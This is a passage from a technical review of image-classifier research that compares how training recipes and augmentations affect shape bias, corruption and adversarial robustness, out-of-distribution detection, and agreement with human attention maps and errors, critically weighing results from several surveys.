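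A loss in a whole class is even harder to interpret. Strong cropping did not lower accuracy on barn spiders under the ReaL labels, so there may be no real loss to attribute to the spider's web, even though Shah and colleagues found that flips and crops strengthened the response to webs.

The academic gowns are a better candidate, but at least two cues could be responsible. Cropping may have taught the network to treat the fabric of a gown as a sign of a mortarboard, or to respond more strongly to the cap whenever one is visible. Either change would make the network label more photographs of gowns "mortarboard". Editing the cap out of those photographs would help distinguish the two, but neither Balestriero and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues ran that test.

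Other summary scores have the same limitation. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) compared seven augmentations and found it hard to draw conclusions about their effects from accuracy, precision and recall alone. All seven improved performance over the baseline. The paper therefore used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's answer.

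## Surveys of many networks trained in different ways

Testing the effect of one method requires training new networks with and without it, and engineers usually combine several methods. Researchers have therefore also compared networks that were already trained, looking for correlations between their accuracy, the cues they use and their robustness. These surveys can cover complete training recipes, but any difference between the networks could explain a correlation.

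Architecture is one of the largest differences between the surveyed networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports a shape bias of 11% for VGG-16, 22% for ResNet-50 and 50% for Inception v3, all convolutional networks trained with standard random crops and no other augmentation. Comparing a VGG-16 trained with one augmentation to an Inception v3 trained with another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the architectures.

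Differences in architecture can reverse the correlation between accuracy and shape bias. More accurate networks had a higher shape bias when the researchers varied the architecture and kept the training method the same, but a lower one when they kept ResNet-50 and varied the training.

Comparing networks with the same architecture still does not isolate the effect of a single training method. For example, a recipe called A1 trains for 600 epochs instead of the usual 90, adds RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, and randomly skips some layers during training. It also changes the optimiser and uses a loss function that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If an A1 network has a lower shape bias than a standard one, any of these changes could be responsible, alone or in combination. Nearly all recipes include random cropping, so we can learn very little about its effect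 from correlations across recipes.

### Shape bias and accuracy in 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet photographs or altered versions of them. Besides a standard network, the collection contained:

- 15 networks from one series of adversarial training runs, with attack limits from zero upwards
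- 12 networks trained with various augmentations
- 10 networks trained with complete modern recipes
- 6 networks that first learned from unlabelled images by contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image
- 3 networks trained on stylised images
- 1 network whose filters stayed at their random starting values

They ran every test themselves because they had found that published results often used incompatible image preprocessing. They calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the networks on two measures. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation.

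Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary photographs (about −0.8, calculated from the reported values). More accurate networks thus tended to follow texture more often when shape and texture conflicted.

Two groups of networks produce most of this correlation. In the 15 adversarially trained networks, accuracy falls and shape bias rises as the training gets stronger, with a correlation of about −0.99. The ten modern recipes produce high accuracy and low shape bias. Among the 12 augmentation networks, the correlation is only about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that an augmentation that raises accuracy will also lower shape bias.

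The next table shows that shape bias is a poor predictor of robustness. "Under attack" means a PGD attack that can change each pixel value by at most 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a randomly altered neural network. TorchVision V2 is another modern training recipe, similar to A1.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corruptions | Sketches | Under attack |
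|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| TorchVision V2 recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 24.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |

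The TorchVision recipe lowered shape bias slightly but improved accuracy on all four tests. DeepAugment and AugMix more than doubled shape bias and gave the best accuracy on corrupted images and sketches. Training only on stylised images raised shape bias much further, but the resulting network was less accurate than the standard one on photographs, on corrupted images and under attack.

Adversarially trained networks followed a separate pattern, in which accuracy on changed styles and under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower on either side. Much of the decline at high shape bias is a loss of general accuracy. The network trained with a limit of 8/255 gets only 54.5% of clean images right, but the test attack lowers this by just 2 points. All 15 networks used the same settings apart from the attack, so Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the smooth pattern may not hold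 for other adversarial training.

Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on images in changed styles, but not with accuracy on corrupted images or under attack. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested can predict generalisation as a whole. This extends Mummadi and colleagues' finding that a network can gain shape bias without becoming more robust to corruptions.

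### Reliance on fine detail

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network classified images containing only high frequencies. They removed the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies from the test images, leaving faint patterns that people can hardly recognise. They divided accuracy on these images by accuracy on the originals and averaged the results.

Networks that could use these patterns were generally more accurate on ordinary photographs, corrupted images and images in changed styles, but less accurate under attack. Of all the correlations in the survey, this one best fits the theory that networks can gain accuracy from cues that people do not use and attackers can easily change.

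However, the effect is small in absolute terms. Even the network that relied most on high frequencies classified only about 9% of the filtered images correctly, and most networks classified 1% or 2% correctly. Robustness at first rose with accuracy on these images, then levelled off or fell. Adversarial training also contributes to the correlation, because it both makes networks almost insensitive to high frequencies and lowers their accuracy, though neither change need cause the other.

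Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frequency shortcuts in the data could explain the better results, but they doubt that so many different test sets contain the same shortcuts. Wang and colleagues later found that such shortcuts can still work on corrupted images but tend to fail on cartoons and paintings, which partly supports this doubt. The correlation in the 48 networks extends to images with changed styles, so such shortcuts probably do not explain all of it.

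Reliance on low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of generalisation, but it did correlate with higher accuracy under adversarial attack. This makes sense because attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter high frequencies.

Another measure was the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. This band is about one octave wide in people and was 5.7 octaves wide in the standard network. The modern recipes narrowed it to between about 3.7 and 4.7 octaves, closer to the human width, although they also made networks follow texture slightly more often. Networks with narrower bands were generally more accurate on photographs and corrupted images.

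### Whether the shape-bias test is at fault

The negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy depends on the cue-conflict images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* argues that these images are a poor test, partly because many of the cues are hard to recognise. In its study, 22 people saw examples of each category and were then asked to name both cues. They identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

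Another criticism is that the test counts only answers in 16 broad categories, although the networks choose between 1,000 classes. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If the test includes cats but not rabbits, it records "cat", which counts as a shape answer if the image has a cat's outline.

Restricting the categories makes a large difference. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the convolutional networks tested identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted categories, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Most of the shape answers in the restricted test were therefore for images that the networks put in another class when all 1,000 were allowed.

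Their replacement test shows each cue on its own. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images show only an object's outlines, drawn in white on black. The texture images show shuffled patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

The score, called sensitivity, depends on how high the correct class $i$ comes in the network's ranking of all classes:

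$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$. If the correct class ranks first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3$, or about 0.53. Shape and texture have separate sensitivities, so a network can improve on both.

The researchers tested 32 ResNet-50 networks, many from the same published sources as Gavrikov and Keuper's. The table compares the two tests on some of these networks. The accuracy in the last row comes from Gavrikov and Keuper.

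| Training | Accuracy | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity, new test | Texture sensitivity, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A1 recipe | 80.1% | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| TorchVision V2 recipe | 80.3% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 32% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 56.1% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

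The two modern recipes seem to reduce the use of shape slightly on the old test, but on the new test they made networks better at recognising both shapes and textures. Adversarial training more than tripled shape bias on the old test but made the network worse at recognising either cue in isolation. Its high shape bias apparently comes from giving fewer texture answers on the old images rather than from recognising shapes better.

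Across the 32 networks, more accurate networks were more sensitive to both cues. The researchers also calculated a relative preference from the two sensitivities. More accurate networks had a stronger relative preference for shape, the reverse of the old result.

The researchers reproduced the negative correlation when they used the old images, so the new results do not overturn it. The old test measures which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict, while the new one measures how well the network recognises each cue alone. A network could become better at recognising outlines and still classify conflict images by texture, especially if those images contain more texture than shape. The new results do undermine the inference that accurate networks have lost the ability to use shape.

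The new test has its own weaknesses. White outlines look very different from photographs, so a high shape score may partly reflect a general ability to handle unusual images. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so dividing one by the sum of the two does not show which cue a network would rely on for the same object.

The results also depend on the choice of classes. The researchers judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after augmentations that disturb texture. With distinctive classes, all four kinds of training expected to favour shape did so. With less distinctive classes, none of the four had a statistically significant effect, but adversarial training did, although they had expected it to have none. The researchers take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but it also means the results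 may not apply to the many ImageNet classes that people recognise by a mixture of shape and texture.

### Complete recipes and robustness

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 networks with many architectures on nine measures: accuracy, adversarial robustness, corruption robustness, robustness to distribution shift, calibration error (how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy), class balance, reliance on the object instead of the background, shape bias, and size. It divides all three robustness scores by clean accuracy, so a network that gets 80% of clean images and 40% of corrupted images right has a corruption robustness of 0.50.

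To compare training methods fairly, networks were matched by architecture. Each of the 19 architectures had a standard version and versions trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes, which last 600, 300 and 100 epochs respectively. An asterisk marks a difference from standard training with $p < 0.05$.

| Measure | Standard | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
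| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.47* | 0.41* | 0.32* |
| Corruption robustness | 0.50 | 0.06* | 0.06* | 0.04* |
| Robustness to distribution shift | 0.52 | 0.31* | 0.30* | 0.27* |
| Class balance | 0.78 | 0.75* | 0.75* | 0.76* |
| Shape bias | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17* |

If these figures are right, the recipes nearly eliminate corruption robustness. At 80% clean accuracy, a score of 0.06 means the networks classified about 5% of corrupted images correctly, compared with about 40% after standard training. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes move images further from the boundaries between classes, which makes attacks harder, but also fit the networks too closely to the training distribution.

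The results of Gavrikov and Keuper contradict this. The next table converts their ResNet-50 accuracies to the same relative scale.

| Training | Corruptions, 19 architectures (Hesse and colleagues) | Corruptions, ResNet-50 (Gavrikov and Keuper) | Attacks, 19 architectures | Attacks, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| A1 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| A2 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
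| A3 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

In the surveys, all three recipes improve adversarial robustness, A1 the most and A3 the least. The surveys' results on corrupted images conflict. In the ResNet-50 results, A1 raised accuracy on these images from 41.1% to 50.9%, while A3 left it almost unchanged at 41.0%. If ResNet-50 was one of the 19 architectures and had the score in the third column for A1, the other 18 would have to average below 0.03 for the overall average to be 0.06.

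A difference between architectures is unlikely to be that large. A simpler explanation would be a fault in how the A1, A2 and A3 networks received the corrupted images, though nobody seems to have checked for one. The small p-values do not rule this out, because a fault that affected all 19 networks would also produce a consistent difference. Until someone resolves the conflict, these scores are poor evidence that modern recipes reduce corruption robustness.

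The evidence on distribution shift conflicts less sharply. A1 raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 24.1% to 29.2%, and on cartoons, paintings and other renditions from 36.2% to 40.6%. Its accuracy on stylised photographs stayed at about 37%. Hesse and colleagues also used images reduced to edges or silhouettes, which Gavrikov and Keuper did not. They combined the five results with a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low values. If four scores stay at 0.50 and the fifth falls to 0.05, the geometric mean falls to about 0.32. The recipes may therefore have failed badly on one or two kinds of image without becoming less robust on the others.

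The fall in class balance, from 0.78 to 0.75 or 0.76, is small and hard to interpret. The measure combines how much accuracy and the network's average confidence vary between classes. Mixup, label smoothing and the yes-or-no loss all change confidence directly, so class balance could fall even if no class lost accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues attribute some of the differences between A1, A2 and A3, including the rise in shape bias from 0.17 to 0.27, to the length of training. But the recipes also differ in other ways: only A1 uses label smoothing, and A3 leaves out the random skipping of layers. The comparison suggests that long training need not reduce shape bias, which agrees with the longer training runs of Hermann and colleagues, but it cannot separate the effect of training length from the effects of the other differences.

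Across all 326 networks, accuracy was positively correlated with adversarial robustness, robustness to distribution shift, class balance and shape bias. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. But the networks also differ in architecture, size and amount of training data. A large network trained on more images can be better than a small one in every respect, even if part of its training method raises accuracy but lowers robustness.

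Among the 48 ResNet-50 networks, where size and data cannot explain the result, ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other test scores, excluding those on stylised photographs and under attack. These scores are not divided by clean accuracy, so a general improvement in recognition raises all of them. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that training methods chosen for accuracy usually make networks worse at classifying corrupted images or sketches.

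### Recognising images of unknown classes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether more accurate networks can be worse at detecting images that belong to none of their classes. They used 56 ResNet-50 networks, 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images. They adapted the networks from Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, so the two surveys are not independent.

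The detection methods all work on a network that has already been trained. Each scores an image and flags it as unfamiliar if the score is too low. The simplest method uses the network's highest class probability as the score. Others measure how far the image is from training images in the network's internal representation, or check whether the image's features vary together in the usual way.

Krumpl and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

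Among networks no more accurate than the standard network (76.19%), detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, it declined slightly (−0.082). Over the whole range, the correlation was 0.04.

The rise is weak evidence about ordinary heuristics, because most of the networks below 76.19% accuracy were adversarially trained, and stronger adversarial training lowered both their accuracy and their detection scores. The networks above the baseline are the relevant ones, since they were trained with the recipes and augmentations that engineers use to raise accuracy.

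The decline there is very weak. Squaring the correlation of −0.082 gives 0.007, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking. Krumpl and colleagues report $p \ll 0.001$, but a value that small seems possible only if every combination of network, method and image set counts as a separate observation. The full survey has 9,408 such combinations, 168 per network. With only one average per network, a correlation this close to zero would not be statistically significant.

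Particular methods can have larger effects even when the average effect is small. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, naming mixup, CutMix and the TorchVision V2 recipe, which includes both. They found these methods compress the network's internal features, make more of them inactive, and narrow the range of its highest class scores.

Compression like this can make unfamiliar images harder to detect even if the network classifies more images correctly. Suppose a standard network's highest class score is usually between 10 and 20 for familiar images and between 5 and 12 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 12 separates most of them. If training compresses these ranges to 8–11 and 7–10, no threshold separates them nearly as well. Mixup and CutMix plausibly cause this compression because their blended labels train the network to divide its confidence between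 classes.

The size of the decline depended on the detection method. It was large for ReAct and SCALE, which adjust a network's internal activations before calculating a score. GRAM, which uses the relationships between features in many layers, did only 1.7 points worse on average on the other networks than on the standard one. One method based on class probabilities showed no decline.

Several detection methods also gave their best or nearly best results on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. Krumpl and colleagues adjusted the methods' settings for the networks they tested, but a method designed around one network's activations may still work best on that network. Part of the decline could therefore come from overly specialised detection methods rather than a loss of information in the networks.

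An analysis of variance supports this. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in detection scores. Particular pairings of network and method accounted for 21%, far more than the choice of network or method alone. Without the most difficult images, which closely resemble ImageNet classes, the pairings' share rose to 33%.

Higher accuracy also automatically improves the results of some detection methods. Detection based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 90.7% when the network classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it got them wrong. If these two figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from about 85.2% to 86.1%, because the network would misclassify fewer familiar images. If the overall AUROC of such a method stays flat as accuracy rises, at least one of the two figures must have fallen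 slightly. GRAM had an AUROC of 89.7% in both cases, so it would gain nothing from higher accuracy.

### Larger models and more data

These comparisons mostly use ResNet-50, which is small by current standards. Hesse and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions and classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. They matched 24 of these models with networks of the same architecture trained on labelled images.

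The vision-language models were less accurate on ImageNet (74% compared with 81%) but much more robust to distribution shift (1.00 compared with 0.56). They also had higher shape bias (0.56 compared with 0.35) and class balance (0.90 compared with 0.79). All these differences had $p < 0.05$. Corruption robustness was nearly the same, and adversarial robustness was lower (0.10 compared with 0.18), though not significantly at that level. Some of the distribution-shift tests have only 16 broad categories, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that sketches and photographs were equally difficult.

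These models are less accurate but more robust to changed styles, which resembles the familiar trade-off. The difference cannot be attributed to a training heuristic, because the models were not trained on ImageNet's labels and learned from far larger collections that include drawings and paintings.

Some pre-training methods improved both accuracy and robustness. Hesse and colleagues compared 25 networks trained from the start on labelled images with matching networks that first learned without labels and then trained fully on ImageNet. The pre-trained networks had higher accuracy (84% versus 81%), adversarial robustness (0.24 versus 0.16) and robustness to distribution shift (0.73 versus 0.58), all with $p < 0.05$. They had often seen more images, which may explain much of the gain.

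More data does not always change which cues a network relies on. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images. It generalised better than the standard network, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

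## Comparisons with what people look at and how they err

Shape bias compares networks with people only on whether they classify images by shape or by texture. Researchers also use two broader comparisons that don't require naming a cue in advance. One tests whether networks and people rely on the same parts of an image. The other tests whether they misclassify the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

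### Which parts of an image matter

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet. Most of their human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. The game copies these parts onto a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Averaging over players gives a map of how often people chose each pixel. The collection covers 196,499 images.

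For each network, Fel and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. They then ranked the pixels of an image by their importance to people and to the network, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. People do not fully agree with one another, and maps from two random halves of the players had an average correlation of 0.66. Fel and colleagues divided each network's correlation by 0.66, so 100% means that a network matches people as well as people match each other. A raw correlation of 0.25 would become $0.25/0.66$, or 38%.

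DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, had the highest alignment, at 38%. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its alignment was only 22%. BagNet-33, which classifies images from small patches and is only 63% accurate, also had 22% alignment.

All these figures are low. Players tend to mark the middle of the picture, so Fel and colleagues also tested a single average map, used for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this map did.

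The same trade-off appeared in two other data sets. One came from Clicktionary, a similar game with 200 images and a human partner. The human partner makes it a useful check, because ClickMe paired players with a VGG-16 network, and they may have learned to mark whatever helps a network. In the other, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. BagNet-33 best matched how people's accuracy rose as more pixels were visible.

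The decline from 38% to 22% can't be attributed to training heuristics, because Fel and colleagues did not compare versions of one network trained with and without a given heuristic. Their sample included convolutional networks, transformers, and networks that were trained on extra data, first trained without labels, or trained for robustness, so architecture, data and training recipe all changed together.

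The maps are also uncertain evidence. Benz and colleagues found that normalisation makes a network's gradient change direction when a little noise is added to the image. A gradient map could therefore become less like the human one even if the network still relied on the same regions. Fel (2024) adds in *Sparks of Explainability* that such maps show which regions a network relies on but not what it detects there. A person and a network might both rely on a dog's head, but the person might use the ears and the network the fur.

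### Training networks to match the human maps

Fel and colleagues then tested whether a network could be both accurate and aligned with people. They added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's map $g$ and the human map $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \left[z(P_i(g))\right]^+ - \left[z(P_i(\phi))\right]^+\right\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

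The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last is weight decay. In the middle term, $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ sizes, so the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so the comparison covers only regions of above-average importance. For images without a human map, the network trains on only the other two terms.

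They trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 improved similarly. EfficientNet-B0's alignment also rose substantially, but its accuracy barely improved.

Some of the gain in alignment is unsurprising, because Fel and colleagues trained the networks on ClickMe maps and then tested them on ClickMe maps of other images. The animal experiment is better evidence, because the retrained networks also matched people's decisions more closely in that task, even though the added loss did not target those decisions. The gain in accuracy is most convincing for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, where Fel and colleagues confirmed that the same training recipe without the added loss only matched published results.

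That recipe included mirror flips, mixup and label smoothing. Networks trained with these heuristics can therefore rely on roughly the same regions as people without losing accuracy. The heuristics may still affect alignment, since the added loss may have outweighed their effect. The experiment did not include the largest models.

These experiments measured accuracy and alignment, not robustness. Fel's thesis reports that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose output can never change by more than their input does, tend to be more robust and to have maps closer to human explanations.

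### Agreement on mistakes

A network can look at the same regions as people and still fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in an earlier paper that is also called *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this, called error consistency. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image, and compares this with the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

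$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With an observed agreement of $c_{\text{obs}}$, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a network classifies 70 correctly. By chance, they would agree on $0.8\times0.7 + 0.2\times0.3$, or 62% of the images. If both are right on 65 images and both are wrong on 15, they actually agree on 80%. Error consistency is then $(0.80-0.62)/0.38$, or about 0.47. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same images.

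Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen convolutional networks with ten people on line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. Errors were more consistent among the networks than among the people, but error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and cue-conflict images. On the line drawings, the errors of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people's errors. All sixteen networks came from the same software library and were trained on ImageNet, so their shared errors could come from the data, the training methods or convolution.

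Error consistency depends more on accuracy than its formula suggests. If a person gets 80% of the images right, a network with 80% accuracy could reach an error consistency of 1, but a network with 95% accuracy can reach at most 0.35. Even if the more accurate network fails only on images that the person also gets wrong, the two still disagree on 15 of every 100 images, which the network gets right and the person gets wrong. A perfect network always scores 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) analyse this limit in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and warn that a network may appear less human-like only because it is more accurate.

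They recommend using images that people classify correctly half the time. Error consistency then equals the share of answers a network would have to copy from people to get the same score, if it answered the rest independently. This makes the score easier to interpret but does not remove the limit. If people get 50% of the images right and a network gets 90%, the highest possible score is still 0.2.

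Klein and colleagues also show that estimates of error consistency are noisy. With 400 images, a 95% confidence interval can be 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 benchmark. When they recalculated published results, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant. If a heuristic changed error consistency by a few hundredths, an experiment of the usual size would probably miss it.

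### How much of the gap is due to fine detail

In that benchmark, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The eye loses fine detail under these conditions, while networks receive the full image. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains part of the gap. They blurred the test images before giving them to already trained networks, and changed nothing else.

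Their main network was an OpenCLIP transformer, a large vision-language model. They compared it with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. Imagen had previously given the most human-like results, and those researchers suggested this might be because it had learned to generate images. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The accuracy column covers 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs.

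| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, full detail | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring closed the whole gap in shape bias and 60% of the gap in error consistency (0.09 out of 0.15). The network's weights stayed the same, so it must already have learned to recognise shapes well enough to classify images by them once the fine texture was gone. Hermann and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues had similarly found that smaller networks contained more information about shape than their answers reflected. Blurring also raised both scores for most of the other networks tested. A standard ResNet-101, for example, reached a shape bias of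 0.8 without further training.

Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength using the same images on which they report the result, which could exaggerate the improvement. However, a filter based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity did almost as well, with an error consistency of 0.365. This supports the explanation that the images gave the network visual detail that the people did not see.

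Blurring may have improved error consistency partly by lowering the network's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, which raises the highest score it could reach. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and that the limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Matching people's accuracy is not enough for a high score, though, since Imagen was about as accurate as the blurred OpenCLIP network and scored only 0.31.

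Much of the measured difference between this network and people therefore comes from differences in the images they receive. This makes it harder to compare training methods by shape bias, because two networks that differ at full resolution might give similar answers on images with only the detail people can see. Wolff and colleagues did not vary the training recipe, so their results don't show how often this happens. Blurring images during training is a different intervention, and networks trained that way can become less sensitive to blur than people are.

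### The training objective

The result for Imagen left open whether learning to generate images makes a network more human-like. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated this factor by training networks with the same architecture and data on different mixtures of two objectives. The discriminative objective $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels, as in ordinary training. The generative objective $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards the network for giving real images a higher probability than images it generates itself. Training maximises

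$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

where $c$ keeps the two parts on a similar scale. At $\alpha=0$ the network only learns to classify, and at $\alpha=1$ it only learns the distribution of images.

In all six comparisons, the network that best matched people was trained on a mixture of classification and generative objectives. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at $\alpha=0.3$, and agreement with people's uncertainty about ambiguous images was highest at $\alpha=0.8$. For several tests, the poor result at $\alpha=1$ means little, because that network never learned to use the labels. The improvement over pure classification from adding some generative training is more informative. Shape bias, for instance, rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached almost 0.7.

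Unlike the survey of 84 networks, this study was a controlled comparison, and it shows that changing the objective alone can change how human-like a network is. It provides only limited evidence about heuristics that raise accuracy, because it varied the objective and kept the rest of the training recipe nearly fixed. The networks were also unusual because they left out batch normalisation, which tended to make the generative training unstable.

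### Whether more human-like networks resist attacks

If networks are easy to attack because they use cues that people ignore, more human-like networks should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with primate brains and human behaviour. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its performance on tasks such as classifying distorted images.

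They attacked every network with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. These limits are lower than usual because larger changes would have reduced many networks to zero accuracy and hidden the differences between them.

Average scores predicted accuracy under attack poorly. The neural average explained at most 13% of the variation between networks, and the engineering average at most 27%. The behavioural average explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to accuracy under the other two. The engineering result may partly reflect accuracy on clean images, since a network that classifies more of them correctly has more correct answers left after a very weak attack.

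Individual benchmarks varied much more. On many behavioural benchmarks, networks that scored closer to people tended to be less accurate under the two stronger attacks. The strongest positive correlations included those for the shape-bias and shape-match scores of Hermann and colleagues, accuracy on cue-conflict images, and similarity to the brain's responses to textures. The first three give higher scores to networks that follow shape, although Hoak and colleagues describe these benchmarks as measures of a preference for texture.

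The correlation with shape bias could come largely from a few adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training raises both shape bias and accuracy under attack. The correlation therefore does not show that using shape protects a network. In the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper, shape bias did not predict accuracy under attack among networks trained without adversarial training. Picking the highest of 106 correlations also tends to exaggerate how strong those correlations are.

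Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run on them. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how well such networks resist attacks, because the cortex-like layers interfere with the gradients that many attacks use. If so, the overestimate comes from the same mistake as judging batch normalisation by the single-step FGSM attack.

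### Valid cues that people do not use

Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine more accurate than people must use features that people do not. This is plausible, but a network could also be more accurate by using the same features more consistently, since it has no lapses of attention and is not limited to a 200-millisecond glimpse.

Features that differ from the ones people use can still be reliable. In the same study, the OpenCLIP network had a lower shape bias and agreed less with people with full detail than after blurring. But the detail helped it classify the altered images, which were deliberately unlike ordinary photographs. It classified 78% of them correctly with full detail and 72% after blurring.

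Fine feather markings that distinguish two bird species are a similar case. Someone who sees a photograph briefly may miss them, and an attacker could alter them with small pixel changes, but they are part of the bird and help identify it in any sharp picture.

Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the falling alignment. The newest networks may now recognise the objects in ImageNet better than people do, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. Comparison with the human maps cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can a higher ImageNet score, because too many of the labels are wrong. In some biomedical tasks, a biological test establishes the correct answer independently of human judgement. Researchers can then show that a network is right even when experts disagree with its answer, and they can check whether its cue still works on images from another hospital.

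## Attempts to gain accuracy without losing robustness

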